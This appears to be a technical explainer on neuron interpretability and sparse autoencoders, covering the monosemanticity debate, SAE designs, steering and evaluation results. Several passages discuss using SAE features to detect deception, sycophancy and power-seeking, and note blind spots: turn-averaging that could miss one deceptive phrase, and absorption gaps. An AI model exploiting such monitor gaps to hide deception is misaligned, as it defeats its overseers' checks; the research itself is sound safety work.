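| About 70% (2026) | GPT-2 XL, 500 neurons chosen at random | One main meaning, according to Cammarata working with newer AI tools |
| About 90% (2026) | Qwen3-32B, preliminary audits of poles | One main job, often with small related offshoots |

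These figures aren't directly comparable. Mowshowitz, who thinks the essay is important, also stresses this about the rise from 1.7% to 90%. The two figures for GPT-2 XL are the most comparable because they describe the same model. Sampling error from choosing 500 neurons would move the second figure by only about four percentage points either way. Nearly all of the increase must therefore come from better tools and a different standard, but there is no way to tell how much comes from each.

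The standard for understanding a neuron was much stricter in 2023 than in 2026. In 2023, a neuron scored well only if GPT-4 could predict its activations from a short explanation. In 2026, it is enough for the neuron to have one main meaning. For example, Cammarata describes a neuron in a language model that responds to the Titanic and, more weakly, to other voyages and to steam engines. This neuron meets the 2026 standard because its weaker responses are related to its main meaning. It would score lower under the 2023 standard because GPT-4, given the explanation "the Titanic", would predict no activation for steam engines.

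The 70% and 90% figures come from different models, samples and units, so they can't show that newer models have neurons that are easier to interpret. A fair comparison would apply one scoring method to both models, with the same explainer and the same range of activations.

Cammarata concedes much of this in a long footnote. He says the figures depend on the threshold for weak activations, the layer, and what counts as one thing, such as whether closely related idioms in two languages are counted separately. In smaller samples that he studied more closely, he estimates that around 97% of neurons aren't arbitrary mixtures, considering only strong activations. He had removed the overall score from a draft, but early readers wanted at least a rough number.

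### Objections and replies

Reactions to the essay varied widely. Dean Ball of OpenAI suggested that it might be one of the most important days in the history of deep learning. But in Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, he warned that Cammarata could be wrong, or right about the neurons but wrong about what follows. According to a post that Mowshowitz quotes, many interpretability researchers, including Leo Gao, one of Cammarata's co-authors on the 2023 project, thought the essay was only "fine".

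Neel Nanda gave more specific objections. In IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, he calls the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks Cammarata's definition of a neuron with a single meaning is too loose, and that several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic.

Cammarata responds that a neuron's two or three meanings should count as one group, because they function similarly in the network. He says a neuron often seems polysemantic because the observer hasn't found a good explanation yet. That may be true of 4e:55, but it makes the theory hard to refute, since a determined person can find something in common between almost any two things. As a control, researchers could shuffle the meanings of many neurons into random pairs, then ask judges to find connections in both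 the real and random pairs without knowing which are which. If the judges succeeded about as often with the random pairs, the connections they found in the real ones would be little evidence that those meanings belong together.

Weak activations are a more technical problem. Cammarata replies that they mostly add related things, as in the Titanic neuron, and that some seem unrelated only because the tools are limited. His tool looked only at the preceding text, so it missed that the Titanic neuron also activates when the next word is going to be "boat". He is also somewhat against using one threshold for all neurons. This makes sense for exploring a network, but it leaves other researchers with no fixed procedure to repeat. *Curve Detectors*, an earlier study of InceptionV1, used a stricter check. Its researchers classified images at different levels of activation, found that the weak ones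 were natural extensions such as edges and angles, and concluded that any second function would have to be rare.

Weak activations matter because a network could use them to store features in superposition even if every neuron looked clean. Suppose one feature raises each of 100 neurons by 0.1, while each neuron also has a main feature that raises it by 1. Someone who examined only strong activations would correctly match each neuron to its main feature but could still miss the shared one. Yet the shared feature is as strong as any main feature when measured along the direction with 0.1 for every neuron. That direction has length 1, and the feature's projection onto it is 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1. A single neuron activating for its main feature adds only 0.1 to that projection.

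Nanda also doubts that understanding the parts guarantees understanding the whole. In the Hindustan Times article, he worries that a neuron for pointed objects might be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. He argues that researchers also have to explain how neurons connect into circuits.

Cammarata agrees that the connections matter, and other researchers have already traced circuits directly through neurons. He expects the work to get easier because each explained neuron limits what its neighbours could be doing, and because larger models have narrower neurons. He thinks that concepts such as deception probably consist of smaller parts, which researchers will find only by mapping the network. But he calls it highly speculative that this mapping could be most of what interpretability needs, and this seems to be the part of the essay with the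 least evidence.

He says he found similar results in models with trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3, and promises details in a technical companion paper. Neither that paper nor an independent replication seems to have appeared by early November 2026, and the essay hasn't been peer-reviewed. Goodfire, which investors valued at $1.25 billion in February, also has a commercial interest in the result.

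### Telling recursive generalization from superposition

Both theories predict neurons that respond to several things, so finding more of them won't decide between the theories. Evidence could come from how later neurons use their outputs. Storing a car feature across several dog neurons is useful only if later neurons can distinguish cars from dogs by combining those outputs. Researchers could look for a later neuron with weights that do this, then remove only the car's contribution from the dog neurons. If the network is using superposition, the later neuron's response to cars should fall and its response to dogs should hardly change.

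One clear circuit of this kind would show that superposition happens in a trained network, but not how common it is. A systematic search that included weak activations and found no such circuits would be good evidence for Cammarata's view.

Retraining networks from different random weights provides another test. If a network groups unrelated features only because they rarely occur together, many groupings should work almost equally well, so the groupings should differ between runs. If neurons start with one meaning and add related ones, similar groupings should recur. The results may not separate these explanations completely, since the toy model also put some features that occur together side by side. But researchers could count how often the same pair of meanings shares a neuron across many training runs, and save copies of each network during training to see whether the second meaning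 grew out of the first, as "diy" grew out of "iy".

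## Sparse autoencoders: splitting activations into features

Researchers who study neurons one at a time can easily miss a feature that is spread across many of them. The difference of means can find such a feature, but only with labelled examples. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that needs no labels. It learns a large set of directions from recorded activations and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them.

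In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) report that neurons were still polysemantic in networks trained to use very few neurons at a time, even just one. They therefore gave up on training a language model in which every neuron has one meaning, which is the obvious alternative to using a sparse autoencoder.

Suppose a network has one neuron, which is either on or off, and each input contains exactly one of four equally common features, each followed by a different token. If the neuron responds only to the first feature, the network can predict the next token with certainty a quarter of the time and must otherwise split its probability evenly among three tokens, for an average cross-entropy loss of ¾ × ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If the neuron responds to two of the features, the network always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Training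 therefore favours the neuron that responds to two features. The squared error used to train SAEs doesn't favour mixing features in the same way.

### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

The method has four steps:

1. Run the language model on a large amount of text and record its activation vector x at one place, such as the residual stream after a middle layer, for every token.
2. Encode x into a list of coefficients, one for each SAE feature. There are usually many more SAE features than dimensions.
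3. Decode the coefficients into a reconstruction x̂ of the activation.
4. Adjust the SAE's weights to make the reconstruction more accurate and the coefficients sparser, and repeat for millions or billions of activations.

In the basic design, the coefficient of SAE feature i is

fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

where wᵢ is a vector of encoder weights and bᵢ is a bias. The decoder multiplies each coefficient by that feature's direction dᵢ and adds the results to a constant vector c:

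x̂ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

The loss is the squared distance between x and x̂ plus a penalty on the coefficients, called an L1 penalty:

loss = |x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

λ sets the trade-off between accurate reconstruction and sparsity. The directions have length 1 here because otherwise training could halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by halving every coefficient and doubling every direction. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) instead multiplies each coefficient in the penalty by the length of its direction.

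Suppose an SAE has the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), c is zero, and the activation is (1.2, 1.6). Two reconstructions are exact:

1.2 × (1, 0) + 1.6 × (0, 1) = (1.2, 1.6), with coefficients that add up to 2.8

2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6), with a single coefficient of 2

If λ is 1, the penalties are 2.8 and 2, so training pushes the model toward using the third direction alone. The encoder has to learn weights that produce this result. Dot products with the three directions wouldn't, because they are 1.2, 1.6 and 2, which would make all three features active. But encoder weights of (1, −0.75) for the first feature give 1.2 − 0.75 × 1.6 = 0 on this activation, and still give 1 on the activation (1, 0).

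The preference for few features is an assumption built into the SAE. Suppose the language model represents two features by adding (1, 0) and (0, 1), which gives (1, 1). The SAE can write the same vector as 0.25 × (1, 0) + 1.25 × (0.6, 0.8), with a penalty of 1.5 instead of 2. Its output would then include (0.6, 0.8) as an active feature, although the model didn't use it here. A low loss therefore can't prove that the SAE has found the model's own features. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) gives the extreme case of an infinitely wide SAE with one active feature at a time. It could reconstruct every activation perfectly without explaining anything, by having a direction for every possible activation.

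Some algorithms for finding sparse sums, such as the basis pursuit described earlier, are more powerful than an SAE. Bricken and colleagues tried several classic methods but worried that these could recover features that the language model itself can't access. An SAE's encoder is less likely to do so because it does roughly the same kind of computation as an MLP layer. It also runs quickly enough to train on billions of activations.

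Training often leaves some SAE features dead, meaning they almost never activate. Bricken and colleagues periodically gave such features new encoder weights, chosen to match activations that the SAE was reconstructing badly.

### What TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs repair

The L1 penalty makes coefficients too small. In the example above, using the third direction with a coefficient of 2 gives an error of 0 and a penalty of 2. Lowering the coefficient to 1.5 raises the error to 0.25 but cuts the penalty to 1.5, so the total falls to 1.75. The SAE then reconstructs (1.2, 1.6) as (0.9, 1.2), even though it has the right direction. It's also hard to predict which λ will give the desired number of active features.

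Gao and colleagues solved both problems with TopK. It keeps the k largest coefficients, sets the rest to zero, and trains on the reconstruction error alone. In the example, TopK with k = 1 keeps the third feature at its full value of 2. TopK gave better reconstructions than the basic design with the same number of active features, and its advantage grew with the size of the SAE.

TopK uses the same number of features for every token, though a full stop may need fewer than a technical term. BatchTopK fixes only the average. For a batch of B activations, it keeps the B × k largest coefficients across the batch, so some activations get more than k and others fewer. Barez and colleagues explain that BatchTopK SAEs switch to a fixed threshold after training, because otherwise the features active on one text would depend on the other texts in the batch. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports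 better reconstruction than TopK at the same average sparsity, but didn't directly test whether people find the features as easy to interpret.

JumpReLU is an activation function with a separate learned threshold for each SAE feature. It sets coefficients below the threshold to zero and leaves those above it unchanged. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) combines it with a penalty on the number of active features (an L0 penalty) instead of the total size of their coefficients. The penalty is the same for a coefficient of 2 as for one of 1.5, so it no longer shrinks the coefficients. However, the number of active features changes only in jumps, so ordinary gradient descent can't use it to adjust the thresholds. *Gemma Scope* therefore uses an approximate gradient to learn them.

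The table shows an invented example in which the encoder produces three coefficients for each of two tokens.

| Rule | First token: 5, 4, 3 | Second token: 2, 0.5, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| TopK with k = 2 | 5, 4, 0 | 2, 0.5, 0 |
| BatchTopK with an average of 2 | 5, 4, 3 | 2, 0, 0 |
| JumpReLU with thresholds of 1, 0.4 and 2 | 5, 4, 3 | 2, 0.5, 0 |

Another problem is that pressure for sparsity can make an SAE drop general features. If it has one feature for dogs and another for cats, each can include whatever dogs and cats have in common, so the SAE can leave its general animal feature inactive and use fewer features at once. Matryoshka SAEs, which Bart Bussmann, Noa Nabeshima and colleagues introduced in 2025, address this by putting the features in order and reconstructing the activation several times, first with only a small group at the start of the list, then with larger groups that include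 it, and finally with all the features. The loss adds up the errors from these reconstructions. Because the first group must reconstruct the activation without the features for particular animals, training favors keeping a general animal feature in that group.

### How an SAE feature gets its name

Training an SAE produces feature directions that are numbered but not named. To name a feature, a researcher reads passages that activate it and looks for what they have in common. Language models now do most of this work, writing and scoring descriptions with the procedure that Bills and colleagues developed for neurons.

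The name researchers give a feature can change with further testing. In Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model released in March 2024, Templeton and colleagues found a feature that activated on a misspelled variable, "rihgt", in a Python program. It also activated on the misspelling in C and Scheme programs, but not in an English sentence, so it wasn't a general detector of typing errors. It activated on division by zero and on invalid inputs to functions too. The researchers settled on the name "errors in code", and added that the model probably has other features for particular kinds of error.

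The next step is to check the name by steering. If the feature's coefficient is f and the researcher wants it to be g, the new activation is

x′ = x + (g − f)d

Templeton and colleagues set the code-error feature to three times its normal maximum, and the model responded to a correct program with an error message. When they set it to minus five times that maximum, the model responded to a faulty program with the output the corrected program would have produced. When they also added the prompt for a new line of code, the model rewrote the program without the error, though this result depended on the exact wording.

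Another feature activated on functions that add numbers, including functions that only call an addition function. With this feature set to five times its maximum activation, the model described a function that multiplies 1 by 2 as returning their sum and gave the answer 3.

These results are better evidence for a feature's name than the activating passages alone. As Bricken and colleagues point out, an SAE learns only from activations, not from their effect on the output, so its training does not force a feature's effect to match its name. But steering with values several times the feature's normal maximum may push the model into states that it never reaches by itself. Steering shows that a direction can cause a behaviour, but not that the model normally uses it for that behaviour.

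A feature's description can also be too broad. Gao and colleagues mention a feature that activates at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The description "the word 'stop'" scores well because it covers every case in which the feature is active, but it also covers many cases in which the feature is inactive. Templeton and colleagues could check whether a concept was present when its feature activated, but found it hard to measure how reliably the feature activates when the concept is present, since this requires an unbiased collection of texts about the concept.

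### Features against neurons in small models

*Towards Monosemanticity* compared SAE features with neurons in a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. Bricken and colleagues recorded the neurons' activations 8 billion times and trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features. They focused on the SAE with 4,096 features, of which 168 were dead and another 292 activated on fewer than one token in a million.

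One of its features responds to Arabic script. Only 0.13% of the training tokens were in Arabic script, but they made up 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active, and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. No single neuron responded specifically to Arabic script, and the most similar one responded to a mixture of non-English languages. The feature's direction had weights of at least 0.1 in absolute value on 27 neurons. Removing the feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic text.

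To test whether the other features were as clear, Adam Jermyn, one of the researchers, rated a sample of features and neurons without knowing which were which. He rated examples from the whole range of activations, because neurons that seem to respond to one thing at their highest activations often respond to a mix of things at lower ones. He scored 412 intervals of activation from 162 features and neurons, and counted anything above 8 as quite interpretable. The median score was 12 for the features and 0 for the neurons, where 0 meant that he couldn't guess what the neuron represented.

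Features also did better than neurons in an automated test of their effects. Claude read a description of each feature or neuron, then had to distinguish tokens which that feature or neuron made more likely from random ones. Claude was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

One person's ratings of neurons in a very small model can't show how many neurons are clean in general. Better tools might also have explained some of the neurons that Jermyn couldn't, as Cammarata's tools later did in GPT-2 XL. But the comparison answers part of Cammarata's case, because it didn't depend on ignoring weak activations.

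As a control, Bricken and colleagues also trained an SAE on a copy of the model with shuffled weights. It mostly found features for single tokens, plus others that made little sense, so the clearer features from the original model reflect something the model learned and not just patterns in the text. In a second control, they trained another transformer from different random weights, and its SAE had an Arabic feature whose activations correlated at 0.91 with those of the Arabic feature from the first model.

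Replacing the neurons' activations with the SAE's reconstruction kept 79% of the reduction in loss that the MLP provides. The largest SAE, with 32 times as many features, kept 94.5%. Neither figure measures whether people can understand the features.

At about the same time, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues applied SAEs to Pythia, a family of small open models with several layers (*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, 2023). They worked mainly on the residual stream and used the same weights for the encoder and the decoder. They scored 150 SAE features with the automated method and compared them with the residual stream's coordinates, random directions, and directions found by two older statistical methods, principal component analysis (PCA) and independent component analysis (ICA).

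The SAE features scored much higher than the alternatives in the early layers, about the same as ICA in layer 4, and barely higher than the alternatives in the last layer. The absolute scores were modest. The first five features in one SAE scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19, where 1 is a perfect prediction. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the decline may come partly from the scoring method, because features in late layers are often easier to describe by the tokens they make likely than by the text that activates them. One late feature, for example, predicts a closing bracket.

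They also compared the methods by intervention. In the sentence "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", the next word should be "Bob". They ran the model on a second version with "Vanessa" in place of "Bob" and copied individual features from that run into the first. Copying SAE features brought the output closer to that of the second run than copying the same number of PCA components, and changed the activations less. An SAE trained without the sparsity penalty did not have this advantage, so the benefit came from sparsity and not merely from having more directions. However, a stronger penalty left a larger gap between the two outputs even after they had copied every feature.

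### Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4

In 2024 it was still unclear whether the method would work on commercial models. Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on the residual stream at the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

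Their best-known feature responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. Its strongest activations were almost all on mentions of the bridge, and its weaker ones were also on mentions of other bridges and tourist attractions. It was the most active feature on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages. It also activated on photographs of the bridge, even though the SAE was trained only on text. When the researchers set the feature to ten times its maximum activation, the model described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge.

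Famous examples may not be typical of the millions of other features, so Templeton and colleagues also compared 100 random features with 100 random neurons. The features were significantly easier to interpret on average, according to scores from Claude 3 Opus, a larger model. For 82% of a random sample of features, no neuron in an earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature, so the SAE hadn't simply rediscovered those neurons.

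They also found features related to deception, sycophancy and power-seeking, but warn against drawing strong conclusions from them. A model needs some representation of lying to understand a novel, and that representation may activate when the model isn't lying.

The larger SAEs wasted much of their capacity. About 2% of features were dead in the smallest SAE, 35% in the next and 65% in the largest, which left roughly 12 million of its 34 million features working. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI found that up to 90% of features were dead in their own tests when they took no countermeasures. They reduced this by starting each feature's encoder weights in the same direction as its decoder vector, and by adding a loss term that trains dead features to reconstruct what the working ones miss. In an SAE with 16 million features, trained on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4's activations, only 7% were dead.

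They then replaced GPT-4's residual stream five sixths of the way through the network with this SAE's reconstruction. The result was the loss expected of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power. The more common measure compares the increase in loss with the increase from setting the residual stream to zero. By that measure, the SAE kept 98.2% of GPT-4's performance. Gao and colleagues distrust this measure because zeroing the residual stream raises the loss so much that even a poor reconstruction scores well. The 10% figure is more informative and suggests that the SAE missed much of what makes GPT-4 better than models trained with far less computing power.

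Gao and colleagues collected 61 yes-or-no properties of text, such as whether its sentiment is positive, and looked for the single SAE feature that best predicted each one. SAE features predicted these properties better than the coordinates of the residual stream did, and generally improved as the SAE grew. But larger language models needed larger SAEs to reach the same reconstruction error, which takes more compute.

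### Gemma Scope and Gemma Scope 2

Few researchers outside companies could train SAEs of this size, and those who wanted to build on these results had no access to the weights of Claude or GPT-4. Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind therefore released Gemma Scope, a set of JumpReLU SAEs for Gemma 2, a family of open-weights models. It covers every layer of the 2- and 9-billion-parameter models and a few layers of the 27-billion-parameter model. Each of these layers has separate SAEs for the output of the attention heads, the output of the MLP and the residual stream.

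The main release has over 400 SAEs with more than 30 million features in total. Counting versions with different levels of sparsity, there are over 2,000 SAEs. Training them took more than 20% of the compute used to train GPT-3, and the recorded activations took up about 20 pebibytes. Errors in the residual stream damaged the model's predictions more than comparable errors in a single attention or MLP output, because all later layers depend on the residual stream.

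Its successor, Gemma Scope 2, was released in December 2025 and covers all five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, including the versions Google tuned for chat. Building it required storing about 110 petabytes of data and training over a trillion parameters in SAEs and related models (Google DeepMind, *Gemma Scope 2*, 2025). It includes JumpReLU SAEs for every layer, transcoders, which imitate an MLP instead of reconstructing an activation, and models that span several layers (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, *Gemma Scope 2*, 2025).

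The training also used a version of the Matryoshka loss. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* says this was to address feature absorption, in which a specific feature takes over cases that belong to a general one. Users still have to choose among SAEs that split the same activation differently. Google's *gemma scope 2 4b it*, a guide to the SAEs for one of the chat models, lists SAEs with roughly 16,000, 64,000, 256,000 or 1 million features, of which 10 to 150 are active at a time. For most purposes, it recommends one of the two middle sizes with 30 to 60 active features, but it suggests that users inspect the features because the best choice depends on the task.

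### Averaging over a whole turn

An ordinary SAE describes one token at a time. If 50 features are active on each token, a reply of 500 tokens produces 25,000 coefficients to read, and many of them concern punctuation or particular words. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), Kevin Der, Harish Kamath and Ben Thompson reduced this number by averaging the residual stream over all the tokens in each user or assistant turn of a conversation and training an SAE on these averages. With 50 active features per turn, the same reply would have only 50 coefficients.

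They trained both kinds of SAE on the middle layer of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, using real chatbot conversations. In one conversation, a user asked for the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it, and the assistant answered 95 (the correct answer is 88). The ordinary SAE's most active features concerned digits and arithmetic. The turn-averaged SAE's most active feature concerned incorrect answers to number puzzles, which is closer to what someone checking the conversation would want to know.

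Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged the two SAEs on many turns. Given the active features and ten possible turns, it picked the right turn 74% of the time with turn-averaged features and 95% with ordinary ones, which often correspond to specific words. But when asked which features described a turn more completely, it chose the turn-averaged ones 77% of the time.

Anthropic presents these results as preliminary. A turn-averaged SAE should work best for properties that persist through a turn, since averaging dilutes anything brief. A feature active on only one token in 500 contributes 1/500 of its strength to the average, so the SAE could easily miss a single deceptive phrase in a long reply.

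### Crosscoders and what fine-tuning changes

The residual stream carries information from layer to layer, so SAEs trained on neighbouring layers often find the same features. Lieberum and colleagues acknowledge that many of Gemma Scope's 30 million features probably overlap. Crosscoders, which Jack Lindsey, Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2024, avoid this duplication by learning one set of features for several layers.

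A crosscoder's encoder reads the activations from all of these layers and produces a single list of coefficients. Each feature then has a separate direction for each layer. With two layers, A and B, the reconstructions are

x̂(A) = f₁a₁ + f₂a₂ + …

x̂(B) = f₁b₁ + f₂b₂ + …

plus a constant vector for each. The coefficients f₁, f₂ and so on are the same in both lines, while the directions a and b may differ in angle and length. The loss adds the two reconstruction errors to a penalty on every coefficient multiplied by the total length of its two directions. A feature that keeps its meaning but changes direction between the layers can therefore remain one feature.

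The same design can compare two models. A researcher gives the same text to a model before and after fine-tuning, and uses the two sets of activations as A and B. If a feature's direction has almost no length in one model, the crosscoder needs that feature only for the other. A convenient measure is the length of b divided by the combined length of a and b. Here are three invented features:

| Feature | Length before fine-tuning | Length after fine-tuning | Share after fine-tuning |
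|---|---|---|---|
| Names of capital cities | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Refusing a dangerous request | 0.05 | 1 | 0.95 |
| Imitating a web forum | 1 | 0.1 | 0.09 |

Fine-tuning seems to have added the second feature, mostly removed the third, and left the first alone. The researcher can then read the passages that activate the second feature, and steer with it to see whether it makes the fine-tuned model refuse. This lets the researcher search only what changed, rather than everything the model represents, without guessing the change in advance. For features with similar lengths in both models, the angle between the directions can show whether fine-tuning altered how the model represents them.

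The L1 penalty shrinks coefficients in a crosscoder, as it does in an ordinary SAE, and this can make an old feature look new. Suppose a feature contributes 0.4 to the activation before fine-tuning and 3 afterwards. With λ = 1, the loss is lowest when the crosscoder reduces each contribution by 0.5, or to zero if it is smaller than that. The contributions become 0 and 2.5, so the feature seems to exist only in the fine-tuned model, although fine-tuning just strengthened it. TopK and BatchTopK don't have this penalty, which makes them safer for comparing models. Researchers can also use a probe to look for the supposedly new feature in the original model.

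## Testing sparse autoencoder features

An SAE can produce thousands of features with sensible names and still leave out much of the activation. It can also divide up the rest in a way that has little to do with how the model works, or do worse than a simpler tool on a practical task. Google DeepMind, which had built Gemma Scope, cut back its SAE research in 2025 because tests for these problems gave disappointing results.

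### What the reconstruction leaves out

One basic test measures the squared distance between activations and their reconstructions, as a share of the activations' variance. Another runs the language model with the reconstruction in place of the activation and checks how much worse it predicts text. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, give the usual formula for this second test, called loss recovered:

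(H* − H₀) / (H − H₀)

H is the model's normal loss, H* is its loss when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation, and H₀ is its loss when the activation is set to zero. If these are 2, 2.2 and 12, the score is (H* − H₀)/(H − H₀) = (2.2 − 12)/(2 − 12) = 0.98. If researchers instead replaced the activation with its average, and the loss was 5, the same SAE would score only 0.93. Gao and colleagues distrusted the measure because the score depends on this choice of baseline.

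The size of an SAE's reconstruction error can understate how much the error changes the model's predictions. In 2024, Wes Gurnee compared SAE reconstructions with random points at the same distance from the true activation, and found that the reconstructions changed the predictions roughly two to four and a half times as much.

Joshua Engels, Logan Riggs and Max Tegmark studied the remainder, x − x̂, in *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024). A linear map from the activation could predict about half of this error vector and over 90% of the variation in its length. Features that the SAE never learned would produce linearly predictable error, because their whole contribution stays in the remainder. The other half of the error seems to contain fewer unlearned features, and some of it may come from the SAE's own mistakes. Larger SAEs had high error on mostly the same passages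 as smaller ones, which makes it less likely that increasing size alone will eliminate the error.

Searching through a sparse autoencoder's features can't rule out deception in a model, because the autoencoder may have missed a relevant feature.

### Feature splitting and absorption

The features an SAE does find depend on its size. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, an SAE with 512 features had one for Base64 text, while a version with 4,096 features had three: one for digits, one for letters, and one for Base64 that encodes ordinary text. This is called feature splitting. It is mostly only a nuisance, since all three distinctions are real, but nobody knows at what SAE size the splitting should stop.

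Absorption is a more serious problem. David Chanin and colleagues described it in 2024 using the first letters of words, which are easy to check for every token. One Gemma Scope feature seemed to represent "starts with S" but didn't activate on "short". A different feature, which did activate on "short", carried the information about the word's first letter instead.

The pressure for sparsity can keep a "starts with S" feature from activating on a word like "short". Suppose the model adds (1, 0) for any word that starts with S and (0, 1) for the word "short", so the activation for "short" is (1, 1). An SAE with these two directions needs both features, each with a coefficient of 1. If the "short" feature has the direction (0.71, 0.71) instead, that feature alone can reconstruct the activation with a coefficient of 1.41, and the "starts with S" feature can stay at zero. Both reconstructions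 are exact (up to rounding), but the second is sparser, so training favours it.

Karvonen and colleagues describe a hypothetical feature that activates on 95% of words starting with S but misses an arbitrary 5%. Reading the passages that activate it would not reveal the gap. This hardly matters for spelling, but a deception feature with similar gaps would be an unreliable way to detect deception.

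### Whether another SAE would find the same features

Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained SAEs on the same data from different random starting weights, then matched their features (*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, 2025). Two SAEs with about 131,000 features each, trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, shared only about 30% of their features. SAEs with an L1 penalty shared more features than TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity.

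Such a low figure could arise even if all the features are real, because each SAE may learn only some of the model's features. If the model had 400,000 features and each SAE learned a random 131,000 of them, about a third of one SAE's features would also appear in the other.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), Patrick Leask and colleagues found evidence that small sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are incomplete and that the features of large ones aren't basic units. They first added features from larger SAEs to smaller ones. Some of these features improved the reconstruction, so the smaller SAEs had missed something. They then trained a second SAE on the feature directions of the first, and many of those directions split into parts. For example, a feature for Einstein became a sum of features for scientists, Germany and famous people. But the second SAE has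 the same bias towards sparse sums as the first, so its parts may not be the model's units either.

### Random networks and random features

Thomas Heap and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on transformers with random weights. Automated descriptions of the resulting features scored about as well as descriptions of features from trained transformers. This can happen because a random network still carries information about which token it has just read, and an SAE feature for a single token is very easy to describe. The shuffled-weights control in *Towards Monosemanticity* had also produced mostly single-token features. A good description score is therefore no evidence that the model learned the feature, though the finding doesn't imply that trained and random networks have the same features.

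Anton Korznikov and colleagues (2026) instead randomised parts of the SAE, such as its feature directions, and left the language model unchanged. The features of these partly randomised SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. In a separate test on artificial data with known features, ordinary SAEs explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 9% of the features. Good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that an SAE has found the right feature directions.

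### Features that disappear in a paraphrase

If a feature represents part of a text's meaning, it should usually stay active when someone rewords the text. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in TopK SAEs trained on GPT-2. Common features nearly always stayed active, but rare features, which they defined as those active between 0.5% and 5% of the time, often didn't.

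The cause was k, the number of features that TopK keeps. Huang and colleagues varied k and the total number of features separately:

| Features kept (k) | Rare features that survive a paraphrase |
|---|---|
| 32 | 64.5% |
| 64 | 59.1% |
| 128 | 49.7% |

Increasing the total number of features from 3,072 to 12,288 made almost no difference. A larger k also improved the reconstruction, so choosing an SAE by reconstruction error alone would select the one with the least reliable rare features.

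Suppose k is 2 and three features score 5, 3.01 and 3. TopK keeps the first two. If a paraphrase lowers the second score by 0.02, the third feature takes its place, although the activation has hardly changed. With a larger k, the scores near the cutoff are closer together and such swaps become more common. In GPT-2, the features nearest the cutoff dropped out 94.1% of the time, compared with 0.6% for those farthest from it. A training objective that penalises these swaps raised the survival rate of rare features by 8.8 percentage points.

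Some of the losses are expected, since a feature for a particular word should disappear when the word does. The SAEs were also small and trained on at most 10 million tokens, far fewer than Gemma Scope's, so the percentages may not apply to larger SAEs trained on more data. However, Huang and colleagues found the same link between the cutoff and lost features in Qwen and Gemma models.

### Adding up the effects of several features

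People who explain or steer a model with several SAE features usually assume that the features' effects add up. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) tested this assumption on three open models in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active features, removed random subsets of them, and measured how the model's output changed. They checked how much of the variation in these changes they could predict by adding up one effect per feature.

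On simple tasks, the SAE's directions explained nearly all of the variation. As a control, the researchers rotated the 16 contributions within the space they span, which gives new directions with the same total. The SAE's directions left less variation unexplained than the rotated ones in all 18 combinations of model and task. For subject-verb agreement in Mistral 7B, they left 2% unexplained, compared with 12% for the rotated directions. This is some of the better evidence that SAE directions match something in how the model computes, though another SAE with different features might pass the same test.

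Two features can interact substantially even when adding their separate effects explains most of the variance in the output. Suppose keeping feature A raises a logit by 1, keeping B raises it by 1, and keeping both raises it by 3 instead of 2. If all four combinations are equally common, the best additive prediction still explains 95% of the variance. In a steering test on exam questions, additive predictions ranked combinations of directions much less accurately, with a rank correlation of 0.59. Adding a term for each pair of features raised this to 0.78. Adding up effects therefore works better for explaining what a few active features do than for choosing how to steer with several at once.

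### SAEBench and its reliability

None of this would matter much to an engineer if SAEs did a useful job better than the alternatives. SAEBench has eight measures of quality, and Karvonen and colleagues applied it to more than 200 SAEs of seven designs. Some measures resemble practical tasks. In one, researchers train a classifier to recognise professions using biased data in which, for example, every doctor is a man. They then ablate the few SAE features most related to gender and check whether the classifier gets better at recognising professions.

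Better reconstruction didn't reliably lead to better results on the other measures. Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed activations slightly worse than other SAEs but scored best on five of the eight measures, including absorption, which their design should reduce.

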